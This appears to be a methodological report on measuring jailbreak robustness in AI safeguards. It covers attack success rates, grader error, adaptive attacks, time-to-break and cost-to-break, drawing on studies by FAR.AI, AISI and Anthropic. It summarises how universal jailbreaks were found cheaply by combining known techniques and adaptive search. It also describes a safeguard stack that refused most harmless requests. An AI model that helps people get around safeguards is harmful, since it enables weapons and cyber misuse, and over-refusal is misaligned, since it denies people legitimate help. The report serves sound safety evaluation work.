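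*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and tried them on leading models. None was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where "universal" meant working on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one domain. This is a good result for both models, but it is consistent with up to 0.3 percent of such jailbreaks being universal. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if every combination was equally likely to be drawn, about 300,000 could be universal.

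The number of trials is easy to exaggerate. Testers who send ten requests 100 times each have 1,000 answers but evidence about only ten requests. The bound also applies only to attacks of the kind tested, so it can't cover techniques that attackers invent later.

A success rate based on a few successes is imprecise. One success in 50 requests is a rate of 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to about 10 percent. If a report gives the counts, readers can work out the interval.

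### When the grader is wrong

Testers leave most of the grading to AI models because people don't want to read thousands of answers about nerve agents. These models sometimes count a harmless answer as a successful attack (a false positive) or miss an attack that succeeded (a false negative).

FAR.AI tested its automated grader on 600 answers that its own red team had labeled by hand. Timm and colleagues report that the grader wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers, a false-positive rate of 2.3 percent, and missed 58 of 246 jailbreaks, a false-negative rate of 23.6 percent. It missed a third of the jailbreaks in biology and about a ninth in cyber.

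If these error rates apply, they can be used to correct an ASR. The grader's successes consist of the real ones it catches plus the harmless answers it wrongly flags:

> observed ASR = (1 − false-negative rate) × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

Solving for the true ASR gives:

> true ASR = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

For an observed ASR of 40 percent and FAR.AI's error rates, the true ASR is (0.40 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.023), or about 51 percent. The error rates are uncertain, and taking both at the ends of their 95 percent intervals gives a range of 46 to 56 percent. An observed ASR of 2.3 percent gives a true ASR of zero, because false positives alone could account for all of it. When an ASR is that low, people should read every supposed success.

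Error rates from one sample may not carry over to another. FAR.AI drew 400 of its 600 answers from two weaker models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and chose them so that the grader had flagged about half. Among the 206 of these answers that the grader had not flagged, people found 58 real jailbreaks, or 28 percent. If the grader flagged only a tenth of all answers from such models and still missed real jailbreaks in 28 percent of the rest, it would catch barely more than a quarter of the real jailbreaks, not three quarters. The other 200 answers came from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and contained no real jailbreaks. FAR.AI therefore has no miss rate for stronger models, where a missed jailbreak would be the biggest news.

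A grader's errors can also differ between the models a report compares. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50 percent and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on each. The first appears to have an ASR of 60 percent and the second 46 percent, because the grader's mistakes are mostly false positives on the first and mostly misses on the second. False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and its errors are independent, it would wrongly count about 40 percent of requests as successes after grading 50 failed answers to each.

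Adding graders corrects some grading errors. Franco sent every apparent success to five AI models from different companies and counted it only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5 and 93.8 percent of apparent successes, depending on the model and the attack. But it reviewed only answers that the original grader had flagged, so it removed false positives without finding successes the grader had missed.

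A grader may refuse to judge some answers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the main grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found that 167 of these were real successes. The main grader may have refused them because they were so harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the ASR by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

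A static attack is fixed before the test begins, while an adaptive one changes in response to what the target does. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, so they are useful for checking whether a new version is weaker than the last. They are poor evidence of strength because the developer may already have trained the safeguards on those attacks.

A defense can have a much higher ASR against attacks adapted to it than against static ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. The researchers attacked each defense with methods suited to it, mostly automated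 searches that propose a prompt, score the result and revise the prompt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most defenses ended up with ASRs above 90 percent. Two let through as little as 1 percent of a standard set of static attacks but more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones.

These numbers don't predict how a commercial system would do. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense on its own and allowed themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether it could be broken, not how much work that would take. They also warn against using their results to rank the defenses. But the study does undermine any claim of strength that rests on a low static ASR.

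Franco found a similar pattern at lower rates in commercial models. Against Opus 4.8, static disguises succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts and the adaptive search in 8.5 percent, about fifty times as often. A developer who published only the static figure would be reporting a true number but leaving out the adaptive attacker, who matters more.

An adaptive ASR depends on how good the attacker is, which complicates comparisons over time. On the two attacks that Franco ran against all three of his targets, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 8.2 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for Fable 5. This may be a serious step backwards, but part of the increase could come from the attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later and used a newer AI model to write the attacks.

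Tests of the same model can also produce results that seem to contradict each other. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 5.0 percent of requests. But FAR.AI used only static attacks and looked for techniques that work reliably on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, whereas Franco counted single successes on subjects from child safety to copyright. A developer could quote whichever result it preferred, and readers who didn't know the test conditions would have no grounds to object.

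### Whether layered safeguards fail together

Developers stack safeguards hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two layers each let through 10 percent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1 percent should get through both. But if both layers fail on the same prompts, 10 percent will still get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the same requests get through different safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests. Leaving aside the strongest safeguard, the correlations between pairs ran from 0.49 to 0.65. These were not clearly higher than the correlation of 0.62 between two independent runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place. Much of the overlap came from some requests being easier than others. So the study did not show that the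 safeguards share weaknesses of their own, nor that they fail independently.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show whether a single prompt would get past both safeguards, or what an attacker would achieve against the whole system. To measure the second, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six layers that left out the strongest layer. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives about 14 percent, which is too low partly because it counts the underlying model's own refusals six times. A more careful estimate, which counted only the requests that had got past every layer when each was attacked separately, was 47 percent. The attack on the full stack succeeded on 57 percent of requests, only a little below the 65 percent for the best single layer.

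Most of these safeguards barely hindered the attack, and commercial classifiers are much stronger, so the percentages won't transfer to them. The safeguard left out of that stack, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, cut the ASR from 74 to 3 percent by itself. A different adaptive attack raised the ASR against it to 19 percent. To report the strength of a whole system, a developer therefore has to attack it with all its safeguards in place.

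### Why false refusals belong beside the ASR

With the strongest safeguard back in place, about 2 percent of attacks succeeded against the seven-layer stack. The stack also refused 83 percent of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble the harmful ones, whereas testing the layers separately had suggested it would refuse 60 percent. Someone who saw only the attack success rate would think the system was excellent, even though it would have been unusable for almost everyone.

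Reports should therefore pair an ASR with a false-refusal rate measured on the same version with the same settings. The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. The same stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a second set.

The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, states that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and properly answered 99 percent of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts. The test also includes dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, but the published summary gives no figure for them. This omission matters because false refusals are most likely on such borderline questions.

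The summary also leaves unclear whether OpenAI's classifiers were on during the safeguard test. They were off when SecureBio measured the model's capabilities before release, and SecureBio ran the safeguard test later. If they were off for that test too, the 66 percent reflects only the model's own refusals, not the protection users would have.

The summary mentions no jailbreaks, and refusing direct requests is different from resisting attacks. Direct requests test whether the developer has decided to block a subject and whether the safeguards detect harm when nobody is hiding it, while jailbreaks test whether the safeguards still detect it when somebody is trying to fool them. In FAR.AI's tests, all the models refused almost every direct request about chemical weapons and explosives. Yet among their 1,000 random combinations, Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5,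 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol thus looks mediocre in SecureBio's test and excellent in FAR.AI's. Both results may well be right, because SecureBio's high-risk prompts could include subjects that OpenAI chooses to allow, and a model whose developer allows a lot can still be hard to trick into giving answers the developer prohibits. A report that gives only one of these results will mislead readers about the other.

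### What an ASR line needs

Alongside the date, versions and access conditions, a report should give at least these figures with any ASR:

- the number of successes, attempts and requests, so that readers can calculate both rates
- the tries allowed per request, and the ASR after one try and after all of them
- what counted as a success, and whether the attacks were static or adaptive
- a 95 percent interval, or the 3/n bound if nothing succeeded
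- the grader's error rates on answers from this model, and how many answers people checked
- the ASR for the same requests without a jailbreak, with the same number of tries
- the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refused, and where those requests came from

This takes less space than it might seem. For Birch, with invented figures, it could read:

> Using adaptive attacks, testers got detailed, usable answers to 24 of 200 harmful requests within 20 tries each (12 percent; 95 percent interval 8 to 17 percent), and to 3 of 200 on the first try. Of the 4,000 attempts, 60 succeeded. Without a jailbreak, testers got such answers to 2 of the 200 requests within 20 tries each. Reviewers confirmed all 60 successes. They also read 300 randomly chosen attempts that the grader had marked as failures and found no successes, so up to about 1 percent of the attempts marked as failures could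 have succeeded. The same safeguards refused 30 of 1,000 harmless questions collected from working biologists (3 percent).

The allowance for misses matters because if one percent of the 3,940 attempts marked as failures had actually succeeded, the 39 additional successes would raise the ASR per attempt from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

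## Reporting how long experts need to break a safeguard

An attack success rate measures how often a finished attack works, but not the hours or weeks somebody spent developing it. If a safeguard will eventually fail, much of its value lies in how long that takes, so a report also needs to give the time-to-break. Makers of burglary-resistant safes similarly rate them by how many minutes they resist a break-in, because anyone with enough time can cut through steel.

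### What safe ratings get right

The American standard for these ratings, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. "TL" means that the safe resists tools, and the number is how many minutes it must resist them.

A TL-15 safe has to withstand two skilled attackers for 15 minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. They can use drills, grinding points and pressure devices, and they succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches, barely big enough for a hand. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. Testers of a TL-30 safe get 30 minutes and a few more tools, including power saws, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store. Other classes add torches or explosives, and the suffix X6 means that testers attacked all six sides, not just the front.

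The testers know much more about the safe than a burglar would. According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, they have the blueprints, can take a safe apart beforehand, and get about 20 minutes to plan the attack. The safe industry treats this grey-box access as a reason to trust the rating.

Rules for storing dangerous drugs in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2002) go further and set a separate time for each method of attack. A cabinet has to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, secret entry for 30 man-minutes, and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours. It may also need an alarm that alerts the police or a security company, depending on what is inside. Delaying a break-in is useful mainly if someone arrives before it succeeds. Similarly, a classifier that delays an attacker is useful mainly if monitoring detects the attack in time.

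A safeguard report can use nearly all of this approach to rating safes, including the rule for which time counts and the separate time for each method of attack. It can also be as modest as Security Safe Store, which advertises TL-15 safes as offering "a limited degree of protection".

The comparison with safe ratings fails once somebody has found a way in. A burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe still needs the tools, the visit and most of the 30 minutes to open another. A jailbreak is usually text or software, so a second attacker can copy it in seconds. The person who spent hours finding it may have meant no harm and simply posted it online. A developer can repair a hosted model for every user at once, but a safe maker can do little about safes it has already sold. A report should therefore add two shorter times to the time-to-break: how long a newcomer needs to use the finished jailbreak,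 and how long the developer needs to block it.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known time-to-break figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compares two unnamed models, A and B, released six months apart. AISI measured how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in each model. The red-teamer needed 10 minutes for Model A and more than seven hours for Model B, about 40 times as long.

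AISI also reports that the finished attacks worked 98 percent of the time on Model A and 89 percent on Model B. Readers need these success rates to compare the times, because an attacker who settles for a weaker jailbreak will usually finish sooner.

But the expert spent the 10 minutes on Model A finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, and the seven hours on Model B developing a new attack. Model B evidently withstood the known attacks that the expert would have tried first, which is real progress. The times don't show that inventing a new attack is 40 times harder on Model B than on Model A, because the expert didn't have to invent one for Model A.

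The 40-fold difference also comes from a single pair of models in one of the most heavily defended domains, so it doesn't measure the industry's rate of progress. AISI warns that progress can look "rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one on Model B. It also notes that the success rates measure whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

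In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between AISI's two models. A developer who advertised "five hours" without naming the domain would make its other safeguards seem as strong as its biological ones.

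Davies's team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the safeguards on recent models from different companies. Davies attributes these differences to where the companies have invested in defenses. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

The time needed also depends on the task. CNAS reports that AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5, and days to extend it to agents working over many turns. The six hours AISI needed to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards therefore can't be ranked against the seven hours for Model B, which were for biology. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and his team is looking for better ones.

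### One expert's hours and a crowd's

Reported hours can mean one person's working time or the total for everyone who took part. Birch's 310 hours, for example, were the total for three specialists, who spent about 103 hours each.

In a large public test the gap is much wider. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first test of the classifiers that it later developed into the systems discussed earlier. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each. A crowd can put in thousands of hours even if few of its members work for long, but one of Anthropic's later systems was broken by a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find. If most people in a test give up after a weekend, the test provides little evidence about attackers who keep working for longer.

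Averages over successful attackers have the opposite fault, because they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report an average of 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's older system. Testers sent that system 695,000 queries. At the pace of a later test, about 114 attempts an hour, that many queries would take about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours for each universal jailbreak. This estimate is rough, since testers who automate their work can send far more queries in an hour. Still, both figures could describe the same test, with 27 hours closer to what a talented attacker needs and 1,500 hours closer to the total work a group of mixed skill does before one member succeeds.

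How the time was measured also matters. The 27 hours were self-reported, while Sharma and colleagues estimated their total from usage logs calibrated against participants' reports, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Usage logs don't record time spent thinking about the problem away from the keyboard. People who test physical safes can count only the time a tool is touching the safe, but most of the work of finding a jailbreak is thinking, so that time should be counted.

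### One break in 3,700 hours and none in 1,736

Summed hours can easily mislead, as two of Anthropic's results show. In February 2025, after testing its prototype, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its classifiers. On 9 February, The Decoder reported a total of about 3,700 hours. By then, someone had passed all eight levels of the challenge, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's research, 339 people took part and one of them eventually found a universal jailbreak, so the final total may be somewhat higher than 3,700 hours.

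In the other result, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifier system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

"None" sounds better than "one", but the demonstration had more than twice as many hours of testing. To compare the evidence, suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT), and the chance of finding at most one is e^(−λT) × (1 + λT). Setting each expression to 5 percent and solving gives the highest rate consistent with the result. The inverse of that rate is a floor on the average number of hours per jailbreak:

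> No jailbreak in T hours: λT = 3.00, so the floor is T / 3.00
>
> One jailbreak in T hours: λT = 4.74, so the floor is T / 4.74

The formula for no jailbreaks is the 3/n bound again, with hours in place of attempts.

| Test | Summed hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95 percent floor on average hours per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | about 3,700 | 1 | about 780 |
| Production system | 1,736 | 0 | about 580 |

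The test in which experts broke the safeguard supports a higher minimum estimate of the time needed to break it than the test in which they didn't. A developer who reported only "no universal jailbreak found" for the second test would make its result sound stronger, even though the evidence is weaker.

These figures don't show that the demonstration system is stronger, because a floor depends heavily on how long the testing lasted. Another 1,000 hours without a break would have raised the production system's floor to about 910 hours. If the two systems were equally strong, a single break across both tests would occur in the demonstration 68 percent of the time, because its test was longer. The upper end is even less certain. For the demonstration, a two-sided 95 percent interval on the average time per jailbreak runs from about 660 hours to about 146,000.

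The tests also differed in ways the formula doesn't include. Anyone could join the demonstration, while the testers of the production system belonged to a paid programme. The systems protected different models, and the people attacking them had different questions and incentives. The floor of 780 hours also depends on the assumption that the demonstration ended on a date fixed in advance. If Anthropic had stopped as soon as someone found a universal jailbreak, the same numbers would give a floor of about 1,235 hours.

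The assumption of a constant rate is weak. People try familiar tricks first, so success may become less likely after the early hours, but they also learn how the system reacts, which makes later hours more productive. A crowd also contains many people who would never succeed. If a developer doubles the hours by recruiting beginners who have no chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and nobody finds one, the floor doubles even though the safeguard is no stronger.

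The choice of what to count as a jailbreak can change the floor as much as the number of hours tested. In the earlier prototype test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after a classifier had flagged it. They didn't count this because they were studying the classifiers. With no jailbreaks in 4,720 hours, the floor is about 1,580 hours, and with one it is about 1,000. An attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed, so a report on the whole system should count such a case and explain the cause.

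Reporting partial successes helps when testers find few or no universal jailbreaks. After 30 hours, one tester of the production system found an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. This is more informative than a more precise lower bound, because it shows how far one capable person got in less than a working week.

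### Why a time figure expires

An automated attack later beat Anthropic's first classifier system. The 3,700 hours reflected how hard the system was to break with the methods of February 2025, so they were no longer a guide to how long someone using the new method would need. CNAS writes that an attack method AISI developed in February 2026 began a new era of easier jailbreak discovery. Safe ratings also become outdated when burglars get better tools, but this happens more slowly because new drills take much longer to spread than new software.

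A time-to-break figure therefore needs a date, a description of the testers' tools, and a commitment to measure it again when better attacks appear. For Birch, again with invented figures, the entry could read:

> Between 2 and 20 March, three professional red-teamers without biology training spent 310 working hours (95, 100 and 115) finding one technique that got detailed answers to 8 of 10 harmful biology requests. They started from ordinary accounts, lost 45 to bans, and used their own automated tools. The hours include planning and programming but not unattended computer runs. Ten other testers had earlier spent ten hours each without finding a universal jailbreak. A colleague who had not seen the technique before used it to get the same answers in 25 minutes. The developer blocked the technique four days after receiving it. We have not measured times for other domains. We will repeat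 this test by September or when a substantially better attack method becomes public.

The 25-minute figure makes the safeguard look weaker than any other figure in the entry does, and it matters most if the technique leaks before the developer blocks it.

### From hours to an estimate of risk

Someone still has to decide whether 310 hours is enough. In AISI's example safety case, Clymer and colleagues turn hours like these into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

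The first step is to plot a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards. Red-teamers can try the requests in any order, and they learn how each answer scores on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). Real attackers have a harder job, since they can't choose the easiest requests and nobody tells them whether an answer is right.

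Testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds to their hours the delay that bans would cause. To estimate that delay, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

A test can also understate how much the developer's daily retraining helps, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get answers to every request in an afternoon, before any retraining. A real attacker also has to do laboratory work and might benefit from only three answers a day, so the retraining would come much earlier in the attack. During the test, the developer therefore retrains after 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give several variations of one to different testers to get a steadier estimate of how much retraining helps.

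The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested. The result is E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests answered. E(r) varies between attackers, so the developer treats it as a probability distribution.

The rest of the method estimates how many attackers that delay would stop. Its basic formula is:

> yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Multiplying p(t) by f(t) and summing over all t gives the chance that an average attempt succeeds.

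Safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker with an unprotected model gets Q requests answered per day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same r requests take r/Q + E(r) days. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model, subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist, and treats the difference as the risk that releasing it adds.

In a simplified example with invented figures, 40 people a year attempt an attack, and one in ten of those who persist long enough succeeds.

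| | Time needed | Share of people who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 days | 1 percent | 0.04 |
| Model without safeguards | 50 days | 20 percent | 0.80 |
| Model with safeguards | 110 days | 5 percent | 0.20 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.76 successful attacks a year. The safeguards add 60 days of work, which reduces the number to 0.16. A developer with a threshold of 0.2 can release the model.

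### Where the estimate is weakest

The 60 days come from a test, but the 5 percent comes from a survey of experts, because red-teaming can't show how long a would-be mass murderer will keep going and there are few cases to learn from. In the example, the added risk reaches the threshold if the share of people who persist for 110 days is 6 percent instead of 5, a difference no survey could reliably detect. If the share is 15 percent, the added risk is 0.56, nearly three times the threshold, with the same test results.

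The other serious weakness is that the formula treats attempts as independent, as if every attacker had to find a way in alone. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the extra 60 days shrink to almost nothing for everybody, and the expected number of successes goes back towards 0.80 until the developer fixes the flaw.

Clymer and colleagues have a partial answer. In their example, the developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month of learning that risk is heading for the threshold. They also simulate a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly and that the developer can't block. In that simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers still need time for the other steps of an attack, so the one-month deadline is short enough.

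That result depends on example settings and on the attack being slow, such as making a biological weapon, which may take months. Breaking into a company's network might take only days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone new to try.

Two further assumptions could make the delay look longer than it is. The first is that attackers ask a protected model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one. A sensible attacker would get the easy answers from a textbook or a less guarded model and jailbreak the protected model only for the rest. The second is that time spent jailbreaking lengthens the project by the same amount, which makes sense for the lone novice that Clymer and colleagues have in mind. But in a group of two, one person could work on the jailbreak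 while the other set up the laboratory.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their formula a "toy model" and accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. However, an estimate that always assumes the worst will raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Using one at least requires a developer to write down what it believes about attackers.

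A developer that uses the method should state how much each surveyed figure would have to change to reverse the decision. In the example, the developer would have to admit that a change of one percentage point would be enough.

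## Reporting what an attack costs in money and computing

The hours in Birch's entry leave out unattended computer runs, which take almost none of an attacker's time but still cost money. As attackers automate more of their work, these runs make up more of an attack's cost. Their cost is also easy to measure, because developers charge for requests to a hosted model. FAR.AI used these charges to price jailbreaks in its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026.

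### How FAR.AI tested four models

A program assembled 1,000 of FAR.AI's candidates, the random combinations described earlier, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand from the same set of techniques. Timm and colleagues tried all 1,500 on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 360 harmful requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each. Half, which outside experts reviewed, ask for technical details with little innocent use. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

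Trying every candidate on every request and every model would take more than two million attempts. FAR.AI therefore screened the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the candidate on 8 requests. Drop it if it works on fewer than half.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and again drop it if it works on fewer than half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests. Call it universal if it works on at least 75 percent.

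Most candidates fail the first stage, which requires only eight attempts per domain. A jailbreak that works on exactly 75 percent of requests has about a 97 percent chance of passing, so this stage rejects few real jailbreaks.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 (6.3 percent) | 18 (1.8 percent) |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | 385 (77 percent) | 231 (46 percent) |
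| Money spent per universal jailbreak, random pool | $58 | $278 |
| Estimated cost to an attacker who screens candidates first | $102–206 | $307–581 |
| Estimated cost to an attacker who doesn't | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 |

The ranges in the last two rows cover four domains, because the random pool contained no universal biology jailbreak for either model. Neither pool contained a universal jailbreak of any kind for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that if one exists, finding it this way would cost at least about $14,000.

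### What the $58 means

FAR.AI calculated the $58 by dividing the money it spent on random candidates for Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. It therefore spent about $3,700 in total. A jailbreak counts towards the 63 if it is universal in at least one of the five domains.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the technical report doesn't support this. Most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one domain, and even the expert found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Grok's biology safeguards were the only part of its defenses that held, but a reader of the post would think they had failed.

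The safeguards may have been weaker than they seem. FAR.AI's automated grader missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology, so a technique that worked on every biology request could easily score about 67 percent and not be counted as "universal".

The $58 also depends on the developer's prices. FAR.AI calculates the cost of an attempt from the text processed and what the developer charges for it. If a developer doubled its prices, the apparent cost of breaking its safeguards would double, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

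### Rebuilding the formula

Timm and colleagues regard the average as crude, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and because the average counts ten minor variants of one trick as ten separate finds. They also use a more elaborate formula, which in simplified notation is:

> cost = c × [k + s × (m − k)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the price of one attempt. The attacker screens each candidate on k requests, and a share s of candidates pass. The attacker then runs a longer test on each of those, of m requests in total, to check that it is reliable. V is the number of candidates in the pool, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R is a correction for near-duplicates.

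FAR.AI sets k at 8 and m at 103, the smallest test size that can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time.

Suppose an attacker has 200 candidates to try on Alder, the weaker of the two hypothetical models, at 2 cents per attempt. One in ten passes the screen, and four of the 200 are universal.

- Attempts per candidate: 8 + 0.1 × (103 − 8) = 17.5, which costs $0.35
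- Candidates per success: 200 / 4 = 50
- Cost before the correction: 50 × $0.35 = $17.50

The correction R depends on how many techniques the working jailbreaks share. For n equally good jailbreaks in which every pair has an overlap of ρ, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), it works out as:

> R = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

If the four have nothing in common, R is 1 and the cost stays at $17.50. If each pair has an overlap of one half, R is 2.5 and the cost rises to $43.75. If they are identical, R is 4 and the cost is $70.

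This correction is hard to justify in a cost estimate, because an attacker who tries the 200 candidates in random order will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the four that work are alike. The correction also nearly cancels the effect of finding more jailbreaks. If 20 candidates worked instead of four, with the same overlap of one half, the attacker would succeed five times as fast, but the estimate would fall only from $43.75 to $36.75.

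It makes more sense as a measure of how exposed a model is. Twenty variants of one trick probably exploit a single weakness. The developer can fix that weakness with one change, and an attacker who uses different techniques might never find it.

The two methods can give different answers about where a model is weakest. In the launch post, cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. Under the formula, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. Near-duplicates may explain the difference. FAR.AI is right that its choice of method doesn't change the ranking of the models, but it does affect which domain a developer would repair first.

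### How much the assumptions matter

FAR.AI applies the formula to two hypothetical attackers. One screens candidates first, as in the example. The other runs the full test of 103 requests on every candidate and pays roughly five to eleven times as much.

Screening candidate jailbreaks changes how Gemini's cyber safeguards rate on FAR.AI's scale, which labels safeguards "weak" if a jailbreak costs less than $500, "moderate" up to $5,000 and "strong" above that. The safeguards are moderate against an attacker who screens ($581) and strong against one who doesn't ($6,200). Real attackers are unlikely to run 103 tests on every hopeless candidate, so the lower figure is the one to use. Even that may be too high for an attacker who wants a single answer and doesn't need to prove that a jailbreak works 75 percent of the time.

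FAR.AI also varied the settings one at a time and compared the median cost across domains. Screening on three requests instead of eight lowered the estimate for Grok from $164 to $122, and screening on 30 raised it to $323. At every setting, Grok remained the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost far more than either.

In this analysis, the estimated cost falls as the threshold for "universal" rises, even though a more demanding attacker should have to pay more. This is partly because a stricter threshold takes fewer requests to confirm. The discrepancy is another reason to trust the ranking more than the dollar amounts.

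Estimates of the cost of attacking one model run from $24 to $954, so a report should print the range. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* similarly argues that a range may describe the risk from AI agents that carry out cyberattacks better than a single value, because an adversary can improve the agent cheaply.

### The $14,000 floor

When no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then sets W to about 3, which is the same 3/n bound. If none of the attacker's 200 candidates had passed the screen for Alder, the floor would be 200 / 3 × 8 × $0.02, or about $10.70, which is less than the $17.50 estimated when four candidates worked. Like the floor on hours, this floor mostly reflects the amount of testing.

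FAR.AI gives a cost floor of $14,200 wherever it found no working attack. The formula doesn't explain why this floor is the same for all four models and both hypothetical attackers. FAR.AI made at least 40,000 attempts on Grok with the random pool, so each cost less than ten cents. At that price, the floor for Grok in biology would be only about $3,100, even for an attacker who ran all 103 requests on every candidate. FAR.AI may have applied one higher price to every empty result, but it doesn't mention this in the report.

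The launch post's headline claim that the cost of a jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold compares this floor with the $58 average, but the two figures were calculated differently. When the formula is used for both, the gap between the floor and the cost for Grok's four broken domains is between 69-fold and 139-fold. The gap is probably still large, since 63 universal jailbreaks out of 1,000 is very different from none. But those counts are firmer evidence than the $14,000, and a report should put them first.

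### Why one expert found so many more

The expert's candidates were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. To find a universal one on Grok, an attacker would need between one and two tries with the expert's candidates, compared with about 16 with random ones.

Timm and colleagues found that the expert repeatedly included a few effective techniques, while the random pool contained many that did nothing or made the attack worse. A single harmful technique can make a whole combination ineffective. The expert didn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness, because both pools did best in nearly the same models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93).

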